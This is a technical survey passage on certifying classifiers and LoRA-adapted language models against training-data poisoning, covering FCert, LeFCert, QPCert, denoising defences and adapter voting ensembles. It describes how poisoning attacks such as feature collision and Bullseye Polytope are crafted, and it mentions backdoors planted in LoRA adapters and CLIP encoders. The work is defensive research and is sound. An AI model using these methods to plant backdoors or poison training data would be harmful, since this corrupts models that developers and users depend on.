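In few-shot classification, a developer collects K labelled examples of each class and runs them through a frozen backbone. One standard classifier, ProtoNet, averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a test input to the class with the nearest average. ProtoNet doesn't use gradient descent, so errors can't build up from step to step. A replaced example affects only the average of its own class, but it can move that average a long way because a mean doesn't limit the influence of one extreme value.

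FCert limits this influence with a trimmed mean. It computes the distance from the test input's feature vector to each of the K examples of class c and sorts the distances, so that d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_K. It then drops the m smallest and the m largest and averages the rest:

R_c = (d_{m+1} + … + d_{K−m}) / (K − 2m)

The predicted class is the one with the smallest R_c.

Suppose a class has five examples at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. FCert drops the nearest and the farthest and averages the other three, which gives 3. An attacker who can replace one example raises the average most by replacing the nearest one with an image at distance 5 or more. The middle three distances are then 3, 4 and 5, and their average is 4. An image farther away than 5 would not raise the average further, because FCert drops the largest distance. To lower the average most, the attacker replaces the farthest example with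 an image at distance 1 or less. The middle three are then 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2. The average therefore stays between 2 and 4 whatever the new image shows.

If n is no larger than m, n replacements shift the averaged stretch of the original list by at most n places in either direction. With more than m replacements, an extreme value could survive the trimming.

FCert certifies a prediction if, however the attacker divides the budget, the highest possible average for the predicted class is below the lowest possible average for every other class. Suppose the five examples above are dogs, and five cats are at distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a trimmed average of 5. With one replacement in total, the attacker can raise the dogs' average to 4, which is still below 5, or lower the cats' average to 4, which is still above 3. FCert therefore certifies "dog". If the attacker can replace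 one example in each class, both averages can be 4, so FCert can't certify the prediction.

Wang and colleagues prove that the certified radius is the largest possible for this classifier. An attacker can reach the bounds just by copying images, for example by replacing the nearest dogs with copies of the farthest one. One replacement beyond the certified radius can then change the prediction or force a tie.

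FCert cannot certify a prediction if the attacker can replace half of a class's examples. With ten examples per class, it can drop at most four at each end, so the certified radius is at most 4. In Wang and colleagues' tests, dropping as many as possible gave the highest certified accuracy and hardly affected accuracy without poisoning.

FCert needs only feature vectors, not the backbone's weights. Wang and colleagues also applied it to newsgroup posts, using vectors from OpenAI's and Google's commercial services. FCert took about as much computation as ProtoNet. On images, its certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of ProtoNet and linear heads under one attack, so common few-shot classifiers on strong backbones are fragile.

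Reviewers of the FCert paper questioned how realistic the threat is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who needs only 25 or 50 images may be able to get them from a trusted source. Checking each image by eye is less reliable, because it can miss clean-label poisoning. The threat model also assumes that every class keeps the same number of examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single flipped label, which would move an example from one class to another. Swapping the labels of two examples counts as two replacements.

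### Adding the names of the classes

OpenAI's CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its caption have similar feature vectors. This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples. The developer encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

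*Tip-Adapter* (2021) combined class names with labeled examples without any training. In one comparison, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 60.33% with names alone to 62.03%. LeFCert also combines the two, but in a way that allows a proof of robustness to poisoning.

For each class c, let t_c be the text encoder's vector for the class name and z the feature vector of the test image. LeFCert measures cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It makes two sorted lists per class: the distances from the test image to the examples, and the distances from the examples to the class name. It drops the m smallest and the m largest values from each list, then computes

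R_c = (sum of the remaining image distances) + λ × (average of the remaining name distances) × d(z, t_c)

and predicts the class with the smallest R_c. The constant λ sets the influence of the names, and λ = 0 gives FCert.

The last factor, d(z, t_c), is the distance that a zero-shot classifier uses. Poisoned examples cannot change it, so the attacker can affect only the sum and the average. LeFCert bounds each of these as FCert does and combines the two worst cases.

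Lai and colleagues set λ to 25 for images. Such a large value can make sense partly because CLIP's similarities between images and texts vary much less than its similarities between images, as *SuS-X* (Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta, 2022) showed on ImageNet. A small difference between an image's distances to two class names can therefore be as informative as a large difference between its distances to two sets of images.

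The following numbers are invented to show the effect on a certificate. A test image of a dog is at distances 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 from the five dog examples, and 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 from the five cat examples. Its distance is 0.72 from the word "dog" and 0.78 from "cat". In each class, the examples are at distances 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 from their class name. LeFCert drops the smallest and largest values from every list.

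| Part of the score | Dog | Dog, worst case with one dog replaced | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Names | 13.32 | 13.50 | 14.43 |
| Total | 14.52 | 15.10 | 15.93 |

Using only the images, replacing one dog example can make "cat" the closer class. With the class names included, "dog" still has the lower total after that replacement. Replacing a cat example instead would lower the cat total only to about 15.5, so LeFCert certifies the prediction. The class names give "dog" a lead of 1.11, and one replacement can reduce that lead by only about 0.2 because the examples are all nearly the same distance from their class name.

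LeFCert's bound is looser than FCert's. It lets the attacker choose the worst examples to replace separately for each list, as AGT does for each weight, and assumes that the new images can be in the worst position for both lists.

The weighting also seems to contain a mistake. Lai and colleagues wanted a class's name to count for more when the class's examples are close to it, and their first formula, which uses similarities, does this. The final formula uses distances instead, so examples close to the name lower the average and make the name count for less. The proof still holds for the final formula, and the effect on accuracy is probably small because these distances vary little.

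### How much the names help

Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert on CLIP with five classes and ten examples of each. They drew the classes and examples ten times and classified five test images per draw, so each result below is based on 50 images. CIFAR-FS contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals, Tiered-ImageNet contains larger photographs, and CUB200-2011 contains photographs of birds labelled by species. The budget is the number of examples the attacker replaces across all five classes. In the voting method, each voter has about one example per class. The nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among the labelled examples closest to the test image.

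| Dataset | Budget | Nearest neighbours | Voting | FCert | LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0 | 80% | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| CIFAR-FS | 3 | 48% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 0 | 82% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 3 | 56% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 | 0 | 86% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| CUB200-2011 | 3 | 46% | 66% | 66% | 84% |

With no poisoning, LeFCert led FCert by only five images out of 50 on CIFAR-FS. With three replaced examples, it led by twelve on CIFAR-FS, eleven on Tiered-ImageNet and nine on the bird dataset, which is much stronger evidence of an advantage.

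On the bird dataset, FCert and LeFCert were equally accurate without poisoning, but certified accuracy at a budget of three rose from 66% with FCert to 84% with LeFCert. The names therefore made correct predictions harder to change, without making more predictions correct.

None of the four methods certified any prediction against five replacements, because the attacker could then replace half of one class. Lai and colleagues certified some predictions beyond that point with variants of LeFCert, but only against attackers who could make only small changes to each image.

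### One budget for many test images

The certificates so far treat each test image separately. They assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on dogs and their closest rival class when the image shows a dog, and on lorries when it shows a lorry. A real attacker has to poison the examples once, before the model classifies either image.

LeFCert-C goes through every way of dividing the replacement budget among the classes, counts the test images that LeFCert could not certify under each division, and keeps the highest count. This takes little computation for small budgets. With five classes, for example, there are only 70 ways to divide four replacements.

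Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert-C on one draw of five classes and fifty examples, with 100 test inputs per class. They also used Cora and CiteSeer, two sets of scientific papers linked by citations, with GraphCLIP, a model that matches such papers to text. The certified accuracies below are for four replaced examples.

| Dataset | FCert | LeFCert | LeFCert-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 37% | 90% | 94% |
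| Tiered-ImageNet | 49% | 71% | 85% |
| Cora | 17% | 24% | 41% |
| CiteSeer | 7% | 15% | 31% |

Lai and colleagues highlight the rise from 37% to 94% on CIFAR-FS. The names account for 53 of those 57 percentage points, and the shared budget for only four. On Tiered-ImageNet, the names added 22 points and the shared budget 14. On the two sets of papers, the shared budget added about twice as much as the names. The paper doesn't report FCert with a shared budget, so it doesn't show how much sharing the budget helps without the names. A different draw of classes and examples could give different figures.

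LeFCert-C is still not exact. Within a class, it lets the attacker replace different examples for each test image. For each division of the budget among the classes, it also assumes that the attacker could use everything not assigned to the predicted class against any one rival class, even if the division gives that rival less. Correcting the second assumption would be easy and could raise the certified accuracy.

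Because the budget is shared, LeFCert-C guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions will survive, but not which ones. An attacker who cares about one particular image can use the whole budget on it, so the relevant figure for that attacker on CIFAR-FS is LeFCert's 90%. LeFCert-C therefore suits a developer who wants to limit total errors, but not a person, such as a loan applicant, who wants assurance about one decision.

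### Classifying by name alone

A zero-shot classifier relies entirely on the class names. It uses no fine-tuning data, so poisoning that data cannot change its predictions, and its certified radius is unlimited. A classifier that always predicts the same class also has an unlimited radius, but a zero-shot classifier can be accurate too.

Zero-shot classification may be the strongest option on CIFAR-FS, although Lai and colleagues describe its performance as limited and leave it out of their tables. In *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024) tested a large version of CLIP on CIFAR-FS with five classes. Using class names alone gave 98.48% accuracy, compared with 96.52% for the average of five example images per class and 69.4% for a single example. Adding one example per class to the names lowered accuracy to about 94%.

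The 98.48% is also the certified accuracy for every poisoning budget, while LeFCert's was 96% against three replacements and zero against five. The two experiments may have used different versions of CLIP, so a gap of two or three points means little. CLIP's accuracy is also somewhat higher because its training data overlap by about 5% with CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS. Even so, any few-shot certificate for CLIP should be compared with this baseline. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, also found that the model did better using class names alone than with a linear head trained on a few examples.

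Raising λ does not turn LeFCert into a zero-shot classifier, because the examples still affect the weight of each name. With ten examples per class, LeFCert keeps only two values from each list. An attacker who replaces five examples can raise one of them to 2, the largest possible cosine distance. If the name distances are normally about 0.75, this nearly doubles the name part of the correct class's score. A fixed weight would prevent this. The two remaining image distances add up to at most 4, so if the names gave the correct class a lead of more than 4, no number of poisoned examples could change the prediction.

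Class names help little when they don't describe what the classes look like. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters with labels such as "Tagalog character 1", where the number is arbitrary. Ferragu and colleagues found an accuracy of 6.48% on it with names and 68.96% with examples. For fungi, which are labelled with scientific species names, the figures were 23.21% and 59.38%. For such tasks, a useful certificate has to depend on the examples, as FCert's does. Lai and colleagues didn't test LeFCert on images with uninformative class names, where a λ of 25 could do more harm than good.

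A developer can check whether the class names are informative by measuring zero-shot accuracy on labelled images, but those images must come from a trusted source. If the developer uses the same few examples that an attacker may have poisoned, the attacker can influence the choice of classifier, and none of these certificates covers that choice.

Using class names also means relying more on the pretrained model. In FCert, the backbone supplies the features, and the developer's own examples determine which images count as dogs. In zero-shot classification, CLIP's training on 400 million captioned images from the internet determines both. None of these certificates covers tampering with the backbone. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) found that, for several backdoors in CLIP, an intact text encoder is not enough to make up for a poisoned image encoder.

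## Slightly altered training images and the features they produce

In the threat model for FCert and LeFCert, the attacker can replace a training image with anything. Clean-label poisoning allows only small changes to an image. This limit makes certification only slightly easier with an ordinary frozen backbone, because a tiny change to an image can move its feature vector a long way, even into the middle of another class.

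### Why a fixed backbone helps the attacker

Suppose an attacker uses feature collision to make the finished model label a photograph t of a fish as a dog. They start from a photograph b of a dog and search for an image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The constant β sets how closely the altered image x must resemble the original image b. The head has to fit a dog image whose feature vector lies among those of the fish images. Training therefore moves the boundary between the classes, which puts the target photograph on the wrong side.

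If developers train the whole network, it can also fit the altered dog picture by changing its early layers until the picture's feature vector is back among those of the other dogs. These layers can't change when the backbone is frozen.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, froze all but the last layer of an image network and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one altered photograph. They did this for 1,099 test images, with a new altered photograph each time, and every attack succeeded. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, too little to raise suspicion.

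Shafahi and colleagues trained a head with 2,048 weights on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit all of them, including the altered one. They point out that an attack can't generally reach 100% success. A more strongly regularised head might have ignored a single odd example. But with the head they trained, adding one image was enough to change each prediction they attacked, so no method could soundly certify an accuracy above zero against such an addition.

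An attack with a single altered image failed when all the layers of a smaller network were trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, and the altered image's feature vector returned to its own class. The attack needed 50 altered images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed about 60% of the time. The success rates aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different networks and tasks, but the movement of the feature vectors supports the explanation.

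### Attacks on an unknown backbone, and later tests

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can design the altered images on similar networks. A collision in one network's feature space rarely carries over exactly to another's, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, chose an easier goal and altered several images together so that the target's feature vector was a weighted average of theirs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Any linear head that puts all the altered images in one class must then put the target there too, because the region a linear head assigns to a class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

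In Zhu and colleagues' main test, the fine-tuning set had 500 images, including five altered pictures of ships, and the target was a picture of a frog. Their attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight networks they tried, although the attacker had none of those networks' weights. Feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. When all of a network's layers were trained, the new attack almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues aimed it at several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on every network whose architecture they had used to craft the altered images. Training the whole network therefore makes the attack harder but does not reliably prevent it.

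These attacks allowed changes of up to 25.5 out of 255 per pixel value, which can leave visible noise. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, lowered the limit to 8 and kept the pretraining data separate from the fine-tuning data. For CIFAR-10, they trained a linear head on 2,500 images, 25 of them altered. They also tested Bullseye Polytope, a later attack that centres the altered images' feature vectors on the target's. The table gives success rates over 100 trials with a frozen backbone.

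| Attack | CIFAR-10, known backbone | CIFAR-10, unknown backbone | TinyImageNet, known backbone | TinyImageNet, unknown backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Zhu and colleagues' attack | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Some of the attacks' successes against unknown backbones may be ordinary misclassifications, since *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) found that models in the CIFAR-10 version of this test were only about 70% accurate. The columns for known backbones are more relevant, because many developers download one of a few popular backbones that are also available to an attacker.

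When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the network from scratch on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 2.33% of the time, even with 500 altered images. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time.

The attacks also depend on the exact target image. In a reconstruction of the original feature-collision experiment, mirroring the target image reduced the success rate from 92% to 7%. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed when the attacker can submit the target file unchanged than when a camera takes a new picture, as in face recognition.

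### From a change in pixels to a change in features

A certificate against slightly altered training images needs a Lipschitz constant for the backbone, a number L such that an input change of length ε moves the feature vector by at most Lε.

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and the classifier averages the vectors of ten examples per class and picks the class with the nearest average. A test image is 0.2 closer to the dog average than to the cat average, and the attacker can alter any five of the twenty examples. Each altered vector moves by at most Lε, so its class average moves by at most Lε/10. Five changes can therefore narrow the gap by at most Lε/2, and the prediction is safe if Lε is below 0.4.

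With ε = 0.1, the outcome depends on L as follows:

| L | Limit on each feature vector's movement | Largest narrowing of the gap | Prediction certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 100 | 2 (Lε is 10, but no two vectors are more than 2 apart) | 1 | No |

In the last row, the limit on pixel changes no longer helps, because the proof must cover every possible feature vector, as it would if the attacker could replace the images outright.

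An ε of 0.1 is also very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a total change with a Euclidean length of 1.74. L would have to be below 0.23 to certify the example against changes of that size.

The simplest way to find a valid L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million. The smallest valid L may be far lower, but a tighter estimate alone can't solve the problem, because the attacks show that nearly invisible changes to an image can move its feature vector from one class to another in an ordinary backbone.

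A proof that covers arbitrary replacement, such as FCert's, also covers every small change, so it doesn't need L. Finding L is therefore worthwhile only if it lets the developer certify against more altered examples than such a proof can.

### Making the backbone less sensitive

Robust pretraining, which Sosnin and colleagues used for the retinal scans, can reduce L. The developer still has to bound the features, because robust behaviour in tests is not a proof.

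Random noise gives a bound for any backbone. Lai and colleagues use it in LeFCert-L, a variant of LeFCert for attackers who can make only small changes. They add many different samples of Gaussian noise to an image, run each noisy copy through the backbone and average the resulting feature vectors:

φ_s(x) = E[φ(x + noise)]

If two images differ by much less than the noise, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution. The averages must then be close too, however erratic φ is. For feature vectors of length 1 and noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value, the averaged backbone has

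L = √(2/(πσ²)).

This formula does not depend on the network's depth. With σ = 1, L is about 0.80. Lai and colleagues set the limit on input changes to 0.1, so each feature vector can move by at most 0.08. LeFCert-L then goes through every set of examples the attacker could alter and shifts their distances by that amount.

Noise this strong hides most of the picture, so the features become less useful. LeFCert-LD, a second variant, first passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The formula for L still holds because it doesn't depend on how the image is processed after the noise is added.

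The table compares the certified accuracy of both variants with that of ordinary LeFCert, in the same Tiered-ImageNet test as before.

| Altered examples | LeFCert, any change | LeFCert-L, changes up to 0.1 | LeFCert-LD, changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 | 96% | 66% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 62% |
| 7 | 0% | 8% | 48% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% | 28% |

Lai and colleagues highlight LeFCert-LD's 48% guarantee at seven altered examples, where FCert, voting, nearest neighbours and ordinary LeFCert all certify nothing. But the guarantees for those four methods assume an attacker who can replace images with anything. Against up to three altered examples, ordinary LeFCert gives a higher guarantee than LeFCert-LD and covers far stronger attacks. LeFCert-LD's added noise improves the guarantee only once the attacker can alter half of a class.

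The permitted change is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a limit of 0.1 could change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image by one shade each. Changing every value by 8/255, as Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed, produces a change with a Euclidean length of 12.2, more than 120 times the limit. At that size, Lε is 9.7 and the bound gives no guarantee.

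The proof also needs a correction because the formula for L applies to the exact average over all possible noise, whereas Lai and colleagues average 1,000 samples. The typical error of such an average can be as large as 0.03, which is large relative to the limit of 0.08, and their algorithm does not account for it. A rigorous version would need a wider margin and would have to allow for a small probability of failure.

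Without any poisoning, the denoiser raised accuracy from 84% to 96% on Tiered-ImageNet but lowered it from 76% to 68% on CIFAR-FS. For Tiered-ImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet, Lai and colleagues used a ready-made denoiser trained on ImageNet, but they had to train their own for CIFAR-FS. Denoising also takes a lot of computation. The full Tiered-ImageNet test took about an hour with LeFCert-LD, 51 seconds with LeFCert-L and five seconds with LeFCert.

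### Denoising the training set

Hong and colleagues apply noise and denoising to the training set instead of building them into the backbone. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove it with a ready-made diffusion model and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this thousands of times with new noise, and the classifiers vote on each test image. Rose and Oprea also train many models on noisy data, but Hong and colleagues' denoiser makes the training images look natural again.

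If the winning class has a share of the vote of at least p, with p above ½, the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius limits the total change to the dataset, found by adding up the Euclidean lengths of the changes to all the images. The attacker can spend this total on one image or spread it over many.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, at 15 seconds each. Even if all 10,000 agree on a prediction, the largest p Hong and colleagues can establish with a failure probability of 0.001 is 0.9993. For σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.80. A change of 16/255 to every colour value of one CIFAR-10 image has a length of 3.48, so the certificate can't cover even one image altered that much. With σ = 1, the radius would be 3.2, which is still too small. Stronger noise also lowered the classifiers' accuracy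 without poisoning, which ranged from 92% down to 58%.

In practice, the defence stopped much larger attacks. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 with 500 images altered by up to 16/255. Light denoising, with σ = 0.1, reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. Each test used a single trained model, without the vote, so the certificate doesn't apply to these results.

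The same denoising left Bullseye Polytope's success rate at 100% on Tiny ImageNet, though stronger noise reduced it to between 10% and 15%. Accuracy also fell more on small datasets. With only 2,500 fine-tuning images, noise of σ = 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% but cut accuracy from 69% to 56%.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge the large gap between what they can certify and what the defence stops. They suggest that current attacks are too weak, that the certificate is too loose, or both. An attacker who knows about the denoiser could design images that remain effective after denoising, so the low success rates of current attacks don't guarantee protection against future ones.

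Freezing the backbone saves less computation here than for label flips. Every round produces new versions of all the training images, so the backbone has to process them again before the head can train.

A pretrained denoiser is another model that the developer has to trust. Whoever made it could have trained it to redraw certain images to resemble another class. It would do so in all 10,000 rounds, so a wrong prediction would be certified by a unanimous vote. The denoiser must also be trained on data that the attacker can't alter, or a poisoned image could affect how it treats every other image.

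### Certifying changes to the feature vectors

A certificate can also start from the feature vectors and assume a limit on how far they move. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) does this with QPCert, which certifies support vector machines and, through the neural tangent kernel, very wide networks. QPCert resembles LabelCert, but the attacker changes inputs instead of labels.

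QPCert first bounds the similarity between each pair of examples. If two feature vectors z_i and z_j can each move by up to δ, their dot product changes by at most

δ‖z_i‖ + δ‖z_j‖ + δ².

QPCert then searches for the worst attack by solving one optimisation problem, with two yes-or-no variables per labelled example. If the predicted class still wins at the solution, no allowed attack can change the prediction. The solution can be too pessimistic because the method lets every similarity take its own worst value, even though moving one feature vector changes all its similarities together.

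Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on scientific papers linked by citations, using a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each abstract into 384 numbers. In a two-class version with ten labelled papers per class, they could certify some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change all 20. A certificate against arbitrary replacement of all 20 could not certify any prediction. The network that used only the abstracts is the closest equivalent to an ordinary head on a frozen backbone, and it had lower certified accuracy than the networks that also used the citation links. The best attacks they found came close to the certified limits for small changes but fell further short for larger ones.

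Like LabelCert, QPCert suits only small datasets. The developer must also say which examples are trustworthy, and QPCert treats all the others as altered at once. If an attacker can alter any two of 20 examples and the developer doesn't know which, QPCert has to treat all 20 as altered.

In Gosch and colleagues' setting, the attacker changes the 384 numbers, not the words of the abstract, so their proof does not cover the sentence encoder. To cover changes to the original inputs, a developer would have to set δ to Lε, using an L that holds for the backbone. With Lai and colleagues' noise and their limit of 0.1 on image changes, δ would be 0.08, and the similarity between two altered images could change by at most about 0.17.

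## Low-rank adapters in language models

QPCert and the other methods so far all certify a classifier on top of a frozen backbone. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want to change what it writes, so they train adapters inside it. The most common kind is LoRA, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. No published certificate seems to bound an adapter's weights the way AGT bounds those of a head. The existing certificate for adapters comes from voting, and it would hold just as well if training changed every weight in the model.

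Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). It adds a trained correction BA to a frozen matrix W₀. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves as it did before. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they adapted two matrices in each layer with a rank of 4, which reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But they still trained 17.5 million weights, equal to 0.01% of the model's 175 billion and over 2,000 times the 7,690 in the linear head.

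### Why an adapter is not a linear head

With flipped labels and a linear head, the only uncertain factor in the gradient is the prediction error. In an adapter, the trained weights also multiply each other. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix W₀ + (α/r)BA. Then the gradients for the two trained parts are

(α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A.

The first training step is easy to bound because A and B both have known starting values. B starts at zero, so A does not change during this step. After the first step, AGT has only an interval for each entry of B, and after the second, it has only intervals for A too. From then on, it must multiply uncertain weights by uncertain weights, as in a deep network.

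A box also describes such a pair of weights poorly. Suppose an adapter consists of two numbers, a and b, and clean data push their product towards 1. If an early attack can leave the adapter at either a = b = 0.01 or a = b = −0.01, training then takes it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, respectively. The product is 1 either way, so the attack has failed. But the smallest box containing both results also contains a = 1 and b = −1, whose product is −1.

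This example also differs from a head because the true distance between the two runs grows, from 0.02 to 2 in each weight. In the earlier one-weight example, training shrank every deviation and only the interval grew. Standard proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the gradient can't change too abruptly as the weights move, and a product of two trained matrices breaks that assumption unless the weights stay bounded. Without assuming bounded weights, *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) proves convergence only at a rate of order 1/log T after T steps, which is very slow.

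The frozen layers above the adapter cause further trouble because their inputs are now intervals, even though their weights are known. A frozen layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and random weights with variance 1/768 roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. But interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values of all 768 weights behind each output, which widens the intervals about 22 times. Three such layers widen them more than 10,000 times. Pretrained weights aren't random, and language models have a more complicated structure, so the real factor will differ. Attention layers, which determine how much each part of a text draws on the others, are even harder to handle because they multiply two vectors that may both depend on adapters further down. Sosnin and colleagues developed AGT mainly for plain networks of dense layers and ReLUs.

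An adapter's position matters at least as much as its size, because a small adapter in the first layer makes the input to every later layer uncertain, while a larger one in the last layer affects little besides the output.

Training fewer weights does not always help against actual attacks either. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffered more from poisoning meant to make the model worse overall. Their theory agrees with their experiments and assumes infinitely wide networks in which the two methods differ in a single layer. It predicts which method is more sensitive but does not bound the harm an attack can do.

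### Choosing the box before training

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a weight bound for adapters. Its method reverses the order of AGT. Before any fine-tuning, it searches for a large box of weights around the current model in which accuracy on the original task provably stays above a chosen level. The developer then fine-tunes on any data and moves each weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

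The guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote the entire fine-tuning set, but it covers only the original task, so the attacker can still ruin performance on the new one.

For language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on linear heads. They trained a head on frozen text features to recognise hate speech in one dataset, then adapted it to five others, and could often guarantee that the head would keep much of its original accuracy. In principle the method also works for layers below the head, but interval bounds are loosest for the early layers, so the box would leave adapters there almost no room to learn.

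Ghitu and Wicker's private sentence classifier, described earlier, did include a LoRA adapter, but AGT covered only the 18-weight head on top of it.

### Stability and validity

Voting avoids these difficulties because its proof doesn't have to track the training process. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker split the fine-tuning data into separate parts, or shards, and train one adapter on each. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every adapter votes for a token, and the ensemble writes the one with the most votes.

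LoRA reduces the storage needed for many fine-tuned models because all the adapters share one copy of the frozen model. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

Certificates for classifiers guarantee that the output won't change. For text, this is often stricter than necessary. An answer about cleaning a kitchen could begin with "You" or "To" and be equally good, but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties:

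- **Stability:** no attack within the budget can change the token.
- **Validity:** no attack within the budget can make the ensemble write a particular harmful token.

Stability follows from the usual vote margin. Validity uses a new method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which computes the fewest votes an attacker must change to make the harmful token win. The attacker takes votes from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on, giving each vote taken to the harmful token.

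Suppose 20 adapters vote on the first token of an answer. "You" gets 8 votes, "To" gets 7, "First" gets 5 and the harmful token gets none. Moving one vote from "You" to "To" changes the output, so the token isn't stable against even one poisoned example. But the harmful token needs six votes to win outright, because an attacker who moves five to it, three from "You" and two from "To", can achieve only a four-way tie at 5. If the harmful token loses ties, the ensemble is valid against five poisoned examples.

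The printed formula for TPA is wrong when the harmful token already has some votes. It returns the total number of votes that token needs, instead of how many more it needs. If 300 of 500 adapters vote for the right answer and 200 for the harmful one, the formula gives 250, although changing 51 votes is enough. Ghitu and Wicker's formula for groups of prompts does subtract the existing votes, so their code may be correct.

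In longer outputs, each token depends on the ones before it. If the first token changes, the votes for the second no longer apply, because they were based on the original first token. A passage is therefore stable only if every token in it is stable. If the tokens of a three-token passage can withstand 9, 6 and 4 poisoned examples, the passage can withstand 4.

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker give the adapters the prompt and the beginning of a harmful sentence, then check whether the next harmful token could score highest. They again use the weakest position, which is stricter than ruling out the complete sentence, because a single token that the attacker can't induce would be enough to rule that out.

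### Choosing tools with 500 adapters

Some language models act as agents, which carry out tasks by calling external tools such as a search engine or a payment service. A poisoned agent might call the wrong tool. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 50,000 examples that involved 150 tools. They split the examples into 500 shards of 100 and trained a rank-8 adapter on each shard. Training and deploying all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

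They compared adapters in all 16 layers with adapters in only the last three:

| | No fine-tuning | Adapters in all layers | Adapters in the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the correct tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | – | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one processor | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

Any other valid tool counted as harmful, so validity here is almost the same as stability. The largest possible radius is about 250, half the number of adapters.

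Training fewer layers weakened the certificate, the opposite of what happens with AGT. The proof assumes that one poisoned example can make an adapter vote for anything, regardless of the adapter's size, so the radius depends only on the vote counts. Adapters in the last three layers learned the task less well and their votes were more scattered, which reduced the radius.

Training fewer layers doesn't always reduce agreement, though. Without training, all 500 models would be identical and vote unanimously, and no poisoning could change their answers, but they would choose the right tool only 40% of the time. The same level of agreement gives the same radius whether the models learned the same thing or learned nothing.

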